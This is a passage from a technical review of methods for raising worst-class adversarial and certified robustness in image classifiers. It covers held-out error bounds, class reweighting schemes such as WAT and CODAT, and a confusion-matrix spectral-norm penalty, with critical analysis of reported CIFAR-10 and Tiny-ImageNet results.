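true worst-class error ≤ measured worst-class error + √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) )

The bound follows from applying Hoeffding's inequality to each class with a failure probability of δ/K. For CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class, the margin is 5.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. It doesn't depend on the number of layers, the weight norms or the training method. "Error" can mean any yes-or-no result for an image, so the formula applies to a missing certificate at radius 0.5 as well as to a wrong label.

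Jin and colleagues certified only 50 CIFAR-10 test images per class. Their baseline classifier had 38% certified accuracy on its worst class, so it failed on 31 of that class's 50 images. Exact binomial limits, which are somewhat tighter than Hoeffding's inequality, give 95% confidence that no class has a certified error above 79%, which is a weak guarantee. With the same failure rate on 1,000 images per class, the limit would have been about 66%.

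Someone who has only training images can hold some of them out. Holding out 1,000 of the 5,000 images in each CIFAR-10 class gives the 5.1-point margin but leaves only 4,000 per class for training. On ImageNet, holding out 100 images per class leaves the smallest class with 632 and gives a margin of 22 points, which is wide but usable for a classifier with low measured error. Even very small held-out samples bound worst-class error more tightly than the weight norms do. If a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly certifies one held-out image from each of the ten classes, its worst-class error is at most 99.5% with 95% confidence.

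Held-out images have to come from the same source as the images in use, and PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the same assumption.

### What the theory adds

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so a researcher can pick any network after looking at the training data as often as they like. A held-out limit holds for a network chosen without looking at the held-out images. A researcher who wants to use those images to choose the best of 1,000 finished networks can replace K with 1,000K in the formula, which raises the margin on CIFAR-10 only from 5.1 to 7.8 points. Repeatedly adjusting a network after seeing its held-out errors is harder to allow for, and the safest remedy is to use fresh images.

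PAC-Bayes also leaves every image available for training, which should help most when a class is rare. But the 2012 theorem and the bounds derived from it are weakest then, because they depend on the size of the smallest class. If one of ten classes has 80 images or fewer, they are vacuous. By comparison, 20 held-out images without a mistake would limit that class's error to about 14% at 95% confidence, if it were the only class of interest.

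The formulas may still help guide training, and both papers use them to derive a penalty on the spectral norm of the confusion matrix. To test whether the theory is directionally correct, Jin, Wu and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of three adversarially trained networks and recorded the largest noise variance at which training accuracy fell by no more than 5%.

| Training method | Largest variance | Gap between training and test accuracy under attack | Worst-class test accuracy under attack |
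|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 0.14 | 7.5 points | 12.9% |
| TRADES, a common variant | 0.17 | 6.1 points | 20.7% |
| Their own method | 0.21 | 5.5 points | 33.8% |

Networks that tolerated more noise had a smaller gap and lower worst-class error, which is consistent with the theory. Three networks are too few to show that noise tolerance caused these differences, especially since the networks were also trained differently.

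A penalty on the spectral norm has a simpler justification that doesn't need PAC-Bayes. On the images used to compute the matrix, the norm is at least the mean class error and at least the worst-class error divided by √(K − 1), so pushing the norm close to zero forces both errors down on those images. A small reduction in the norm may not lower either error, because a classifier can achieve it by spreading a weak class's mistakes over more wrong labels without making fewer mistakes.

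## Can training raise the worst class without lowering the average?

Researchers claim that several training methods help the weakest class with little or no loss of average accuracy. If a network already has the lowest average error that any available network can reach, helping one class can't lower that error further and will usually raise it. Ordinary training doesn't reach that point, because it minimizes a stand-in for the error on a limited set of images. A change in training can therefore sometimes improve both the weakest class and the average.

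### The price of helping the weaker class

In the earlier one-dimensional example, a single cut-off separates an easy class from a more spread-out hard one. This example gives a rough idea of how much average accuracy is lost by raising the worst class. Suppose training multiplies the hard class's error by a weight w, and an attacker can shift every input by 1.

| Weight on the hard class | Certified error at radius 1, easy class | Certified error at radius 1, hard class | Average |
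|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |
| 1.5 | 17.7% | 29.6% | 23.6% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 3 | 43.3% | 18.0% | 30.7% |

Near the lowest average error, putting more weight on the harder class lowers its error by almost exactly as much as it raises the other's. A weight of 1.5 therefore lowers the worst-class error by 5.6 points and raises the average error by only 0.6. Increasing the weight to 2 lowers the worst-class error by another 4.4 points and raises the average by another 1.6. Beyond that, the easier class becomes the worst one, and both the worst-class and average errors rise.

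Li and Liu saw the same pattern in a real network. They trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its altered copy. They varied the weight of the weakest class and divided the rest equally among the other nine. Raising that weight from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class accuracy under attack by a reported 23.1 points and lowered the average by only 0.09. Raising it further to 0.25 lowered both. But an equal share for ten classes is 0.10, so the weakest class started at half its normal weight, and some of the 23.1-point gain came from restoring that weight.

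### Weights that follow the losses

Tuning class weights by hand is impractical when there are many classes, so most methods adjust them during training. FRL, by Xu and colleagues, fine-tunes a trained network and gives more weight to any class whose error exceeds the average by more than a set limit, typically 5 or 7 percentage points.

Li and Liu borrow their rule from game theory. Their method, WAT, keeps one weight for each class and one for the average over all classes. After every epoch, or pass through the training data, it measures the losses L on separate validation images and updates each weight:

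new wₖ = wₖ exp(ηLₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(ηLⱼ)

The number η sets how fast the weights change. With ten classes there are eleven weights, each starting at 1/11, or 9.1%. Suppose η is 0.1 and the loss is 2.0 on cats and 1.0 on every other class, so the average loss is 1.1. The update multiplies the weight for cats by e^0.2 = 1.221, each other class's weight by e^0.1 = 1.105, and the weight for the average by e^0.11 = 1.116. Dividing each weight by their sum gives new weights of 9.9% for cats, 9.0% for each other class and 9.1% for the average.

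Each update changes the weights only slightly, but the changes accumulate. If the losses stayed the same for 20 epochs, cats would have 42% of the weight and each other class 5.7%. In practice, the loss on cats should fall as their weight rises, and once that loss drops below the others, their weight gradually falls again.

Li and Liu prove a guarantee for this rule, but it only limits the loss on each class in that class's best epoch, and the best epochs may differ. Suppose one epoch's network gets every cat right and every dog wrong, and the next epoch's network does the opposite. Each class then has a best loss of zero, but both networks have a worst-class error of 100%.

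### Weights from a limited shift

Other methods look for the most damaging class mix within a limited distance of the equal one, much as label CVaR does. FAAL, from 2024, measures the distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence and finds the mix with a numerical solver. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, instead use the χ²-divergence, which gives a formula for the weights. Their method, CODAT, allows every mix with

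K Σₖ (wₖ − 1/K)² ≤ b

and the most damaging one is

wₖ = (1/K) × [ 1 + √b × (Lₖ − L̄) / s ]

where L̄ is the mean of the class losses and s their standard deviation. For the losses in the example above, L̄ is 1.1 and s is 0.3. With b = 0.5, cats get a weight of 31.2% and every other class 7.6%.

Cats would get the same 31.2% if their loss were 1.01 instead of 2.0, because the formula divides by the spread. A chance difference therefore affects the weights as much as a real one. This matters because CODAT recalculates the weights on each batch of 128 images, with only about 13 per class on CIFAR-10.

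The formula can also return negative weights. If the loss is 0.2 on automobiles and 1.2 on the other nine classes, automobiles get a weight of −11%, and training pushes the network to do worse on them. Using these weights is equivalent to minimizing L̄ + √b × s. Raising the loss on automobiles from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers that sum from 1.312 to 1.301 although no class has improved, which is called levelling down. With ten classes, this can't happen if the limit b is 1/9 or less, but it can for any larger b. Zhi and colleagues say only that they usually set b below 1.

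### Different attacks for different classes

A method can also change how strongly it perturbs the training images of each class, without changing the weights. FRL's "remargin" step enlarges the perturbations for classes where an attack can easily turn correct predictions into wrong ones. CFA, from 2023, sets perturbation size and regularization strength separately for each class and adjusts them during training.

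In the one-dimensional example, doubling the attack strength on the hard class lowers its certified error at radius 1 only from 35.2% to 34.1%. Halving the attack strength on the easy class lowers the hard class's error much more, to 27.7%, but raises the easy class's error to 20.7% and the average to 24.2%. The cut-off moves only because one class has more influence on it than the other, so changing the attack strengths involves the same trade-off as changing the weights.

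### The worst training class and the worst test class

All these methods depend on identifying the weakest class. Jin, Wu and colleagues found that the weakest class on the training images can differ from the weakest on the test images, so a method that weights classes by training accuracy may give the most weight to the wrong class.

Reweighting can widen this mismatch. When Jin, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with FRL and FAAL, the class accuracies under attack on training and test images agreed less than before. They measured agreement by covariance and by Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the number of class pairs ranked in the same order on both sets with the number ranked in opposite orders. A likely reason is that giving a class more weight makes the network memorize some of its training images, which raises that class's training accuracy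 more than its test accuracy. The evidence is thin because ten classes give only 45 pairs and the comparison seems to use one network per method.

The obvious remedy is to set the class weights using images outside the training set. Li and Liu's published WAT algorithm does this with validation losses, although Jin, Wu and colleagues list WAT among the methods that weight classes by training performance. Holding out validation images leaves fewer for training, and after many epochs the weights may overfit those images too.

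### Penalizing the confusion matrix

Jin, Wu and colleagues present their own method as an alternative to explicit reweighting. It adds a penalty on the spectral norm of the confusion matrix, which is also the first term of their bound on worst-class error. Jin and colleagues adapted it to smoothed classifiers under the name "principal eigenvalue regularization", though the procedure uses singular values. It repeats these steps in each epoch:

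1. Add noise to every training image 100 times, run the copies through the network, and build the confusion matrix C of the smoothed classifier. The correct label has to win by more than a margin γ, which is 0.1 in the experiments.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of C. Take the vectors u and v that belong to the largest singular value, and form the matrix G with entries Gᵢⱼ = uᵢvⱼ. Each entry gives the rate at which the spectral norm grows when the network labels more images of class j as i.
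3. For each batch of training images, add fresh noise and compute the ordinary loss.
4. For each image of class j that counts as a mistake with label i in C, add Gᵢⱼ times a second loss, which falls as the network becomes more confident in the correct label.
5. Update the network's weights to reduce the total, and go on to the next batch.

The second loss is necessary because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. The published formula for this loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the order of its arguments makes it infinite whenever the network gives any probability to a wrong label. The code presumably uses the reverse order, which gives the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

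Since G multiplies the loss on individual mistakes, the penalty in effect reweights pairs of classes instead of single classes. The weights can be very uneven. If 40% of cats in a three-class problem are labelled "dog", 20% of dogs are labelled "cat", and every other mistake happens 5% of the time, then cats labelled "dog" have a weight of 0.98 and dogs labelled "cat" a weight of 0.001. The second mistake is half as common but gets about a thousandth of the weight. Until the method recalculates G at the next epoch, the penalty does almost nothing to stop a gain for cats from coming at the expense of dogs.

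The penalty doesn't fix the mismatch either, because its matrix is computed from training images. Jin, Wu and colleagues say they didn't design it to do so, but they report that it left training and test accuracies closer together than FRL and FAAL did.

### Results under attack

Three papers compare WAT with TRADES on CIFAR-10 using similar networks, so their results are a good test of whether such gains are repeatable. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks.

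| Paper | TRADES, average | TRADES, worst class | WAT, average | WAT, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | 48.6% | 21.7% | 46.0% | 30.1% |
| Zhi and colleagues | 49.5% | 24.5% | 46.8% | 30.9% |
| Jin, Wu and colleagues | 49.1% | 20.7% | 46.2% | 30.7% |

The average falls by 2.6 to 2.9 points in all three tests, and worst-class accuracy rises by between 6 and 10. Most of the variation in the gain comes from the TRADES networks, whose worst-class accuracies differ by nearly 4 points. Some papers may have copied figures from earlier ones, so the tests may not be independent. The trade-off between worst-class and average accuracy depends on the speed η. When Li and Liu raised it from 0.01 to 0.5, worst-class accuracy rose from 22.6% to 31.1% and the average fell from 47.7% to 44.0%.

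In experiments by Zhi and colleagues, CODAT reached 46.6% on average and 32.3% on the worst class. Standard adversarial training reached 47.0% and 18.8%, so CODAT raised the worst class by 13.5 points and lowered the average by 0.4. Compared with TRADES, it raised the worst class by 7.8 points and lowered the average by 3.0. Its average accuracy on unaltered images was 80.6%, compared with 83.8% for standard adversarial training. CODAT led WAT by 1.4 points on the worst class, but that is a difference of 14 images out of 1,000, too few to rank the two methods.

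Jin, Wu and colleagues report a better trade-off between worst-class and average accuracy. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with the margin γ set to zero. In every row except the first, they fine-tuned a trained network for two epochs. The last two rows limit the ℓ2 size of the attack, and the others limit the change to each pixel value.

| Starting point | Average before | Average after | Worst class before | Worst class after |
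|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch, compared with TRADES | 49.1% | 49.9% | 20.7% | 33.8% |
| Larger network, TRADES | 52.5% | 53.5% | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| Larger network, TRADES with perturbed weights | 56.2% | 54.7% | 25.8% | 37.0% |
| Network trained with 1 million generated images | 61.0% | 61.1% | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| Larger network trained with 1 million generated images | 63.3% | 63.0% | 35.1% | 38.6% |
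| Network trained with 50 million generated images | 83.6% | 83.6% | 64.5% | 66.9% |
| Larger network trained with 50 million generated images | 84.9% | 85.1% | 67.0% | 68.8% |

In the first three rows, the worst class gained 11 to 13 points, far more than chance could explain with 1,000 test images per class. The average rose by about a point in two of them and fell by 1.5 points in the third. The best class in the second row also improved, from 77.1% to 78.5%, so the gap between classes did not narrow there by making the best class worse. The four networks trained with generated images had less to gain. Their worst classes rose by 1.8 to 3.5 points, and their averages hardly changed. When Jin, Wu and colleagues raised the margin to 0.1, those worst classes gained up to 1.5 points more, but the averages fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

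Other methods have had similar results. Jin, Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the network in the second row with a version of FAAL, which raised the worst class to 35.4% and left the average at 52.5%. In their tests on small networks, CFA raised the average from 49.1% to 50.1% and the worst class from 20.7% to 26.5%. So it seems possible to raise accuracy under attack considerably for the worst class without noticeably lowering it on average, at least when the starting network comes from standard training on CIFAR-10 alone.

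How large the penalty's own advantage is remains less clear. Jin, Wu and colleagues tried several strengths for it:

| Strength of the penalty | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 49.0% | 21.5% |
| 0.2 | 49.8% | 24.4% |
| 0.3 | 49.9% | 33.8% |
| 0.4 | 49.1% | 30.1% |

They chose a strength of 0.3 from the same figures they report in their main comparison, so the result at 0.3 is probably somewhat too favourable. Worst-class accuracy jumps by 9.4 points between 0.2 and 0.3, which suggests either that the method is sensitive to this setting or that results vary widely between training runs. The first row also seems to be the wrong baseline, because it matches standard adversarial training, while the method builds on TRADES, which had 49.1% and 20.7%. A strength of 0.1 changes almost nothing compared with TRADES.

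The average can also stay the same while accuracy falls on some classes. In a test on ImageNet without attacks, the penalty left overall accuracy unchanged at 77.8%. Accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62.3% on the hardest third of the classes but fell by about 1.5 points on each of the other two thirds.

### Scoring the trade

Because most methods give up some average accuracy, Li and Liu propose a score that combines the two changes:

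ρ = (relative gain in worst-class accuracy) − (relative loss in average accuracy)

Zhi and colleagues propose a "fairness elasticity coefficient", which equals e^ρ and so always ranks methods in the same order as ρ. Both scores implicitly give more weight to a point of worst-class accuracy than to a point of average accuracy. Relative to Li and Liu's TRADES network, with an average of 48.6% and a worst class of 21.7%, one point on the worst class counts as much as 2.2 points of average accuracy. This ratio is higher for a network with a weaker worst class.

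The rate is misleading on CIFAR-100, which has only 100 test images per class. CODAT raised worst-class accuracy there from 1% to 2%, a difference of one image, and the coefficient rose from 1 to 2.81. A score based on the spread between classes can favor a method that is less accurate both on average and on the worst class. In Li and Liu's tests with another attack, the cost-sensitive training of Benz and colleagues had by far the lowest variance between classes, but WAT had higher average accuracy (47.6% against 41.6%) and higher worst-class accuracy (33.3% against 31.3%). Reporting average and worst-class accuracy separately avoids both problems.

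### The smoothed-classifier experiment

The results so far come from attacks on networks without certificates. Jin and colleagues also tested whether the same methods raise certified accuracy. They took ResNet-110 networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained with noise on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned them for ten epochs with their own penalty or with FRL, CFA, WAT or FAAL. They then certified 500 test images, 50 from each class, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The table gives certified accuracy, and its last column shows the highest worst-class figure among the other four methods.

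| Smoothing noise σ | Radius | Overall, original | Overall, with penalty | Worst class, original | Worst class, with penalty | Worst class, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 71.4% | 71.8% | 38% | 46% | 44% |
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 58.6% | 59.4% | 26% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 68.0% | 69.2% | 42% | 48% | 46% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 32% | 42% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 42.8% | 43.8% | 20% | 24% | 24% |
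| 0.5 | 0.12 | 59.4% | 59.8% | 36% | 42% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 54.6% | 54.6% | 26% | 34% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 41.4% | 41.2% | 14% | 20% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 23.4% | 23.6% | 2% | 4% | 4% |

In the first row, the worst class gains 8 points, or four images out of 50, and the overall gain of 0.4 points is two images out of 500. In the most favourable case, the same class is worst in both networks and no image in it lost its certificate, so only four images changed, all for the better. If gains and losses were equally likely, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight, so this row alone is weak evidence. The largest gain in the table is five images, and five changes would all go the same way one time in sixteen.

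The table as a whole is more convincing, since the worst class improves in every row, by three images on average. But the nine rows come from only three pairs of networks, one for each noise level, and apparently from the same 500 images, so they are not separate tests. An image certified at radius 0.25 also counts at radius 0.12, so a few images certified by chance can improve several rows at once.

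Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned networks that Salman and colleagues had trained by combining noise with adversarial training. The worst class gained 4 to 8 points at the two lower noise levels. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.12 it rose from 26% to 38%, the largest gain in the experiment. The overall figures for these networks, too, stayed within half a point of the originals. This consistency makes it likely that fine-tuning helped the weak classes.

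The penalty is less clearly the reason. The original networks seem to have had no extra training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of ten more epochs. Ten epochs of ordinary noise training would have been a simple control. On the networks of Cohen and colleagues, the four other methods didn't lower the worst-class figure in any row either, and the penalty's lead over the best of them ranges from zero to three images. The experiment therefore supports class-aware fine-tuning in general more strongly than it supports this penalty.

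Jin and colleagues report that the penalty reduced the spread between classes, so the downward bias of the lowest class accuracy probably makes the gain look smaller than it is.

The claim that the average did not fall is also uncertain, because a test on 500 images could miss a small fall. The paper doesn't report how many images gained a certificate and how many lost one.

Testing more images would resolve most of this uncertainty. With all 1,000 test images of the worst class, a rise from 38% to 46% would be more than three times its standard error. At the 15 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed, certifying one class would take about four hours per network, and certifying the whole test set would take about 42 hours. Repeating the fine-tuning several times, which Jin and colleagues don't report doing, would show how much the result varies between training runs.

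### A worst class fixed in advance

The Tiny-ImageNet experiment is even weaker evidence. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a network for five epochs and certified 500 images for the overall figure. For the worst-class figure, they picked the class on which the original network did worst, then certified 50 images of that class with both the original and the fine-tuned network.

| Radius | Overall, original | Overall, with penalty | Chosen class, original | Chosen class, with penalty |
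|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8% | 65.0% | 26% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 48.6% | 49.2% | 12% | 18% |
| 0.15 | 37.2% | 37.2% | 2% | 4% |

The gains are three images, three images and one image. Because this class had the lowest accuracy of the 200 under the original network, almost any change to the network would be more likely to raise its accuracy than to lower it. Another class may have become the worst. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Xin and colleagues, protecting cats raised the error on dogs above the original error on cats. The overall figure here comes from 500 images, or two or three per class, which is too few to reveal a similar loss among the other 199 classes. The last two columns therefore show that one weak class improved slightly, but the worst-class accuracy of the fine-tuned network could be higher or lower than before.
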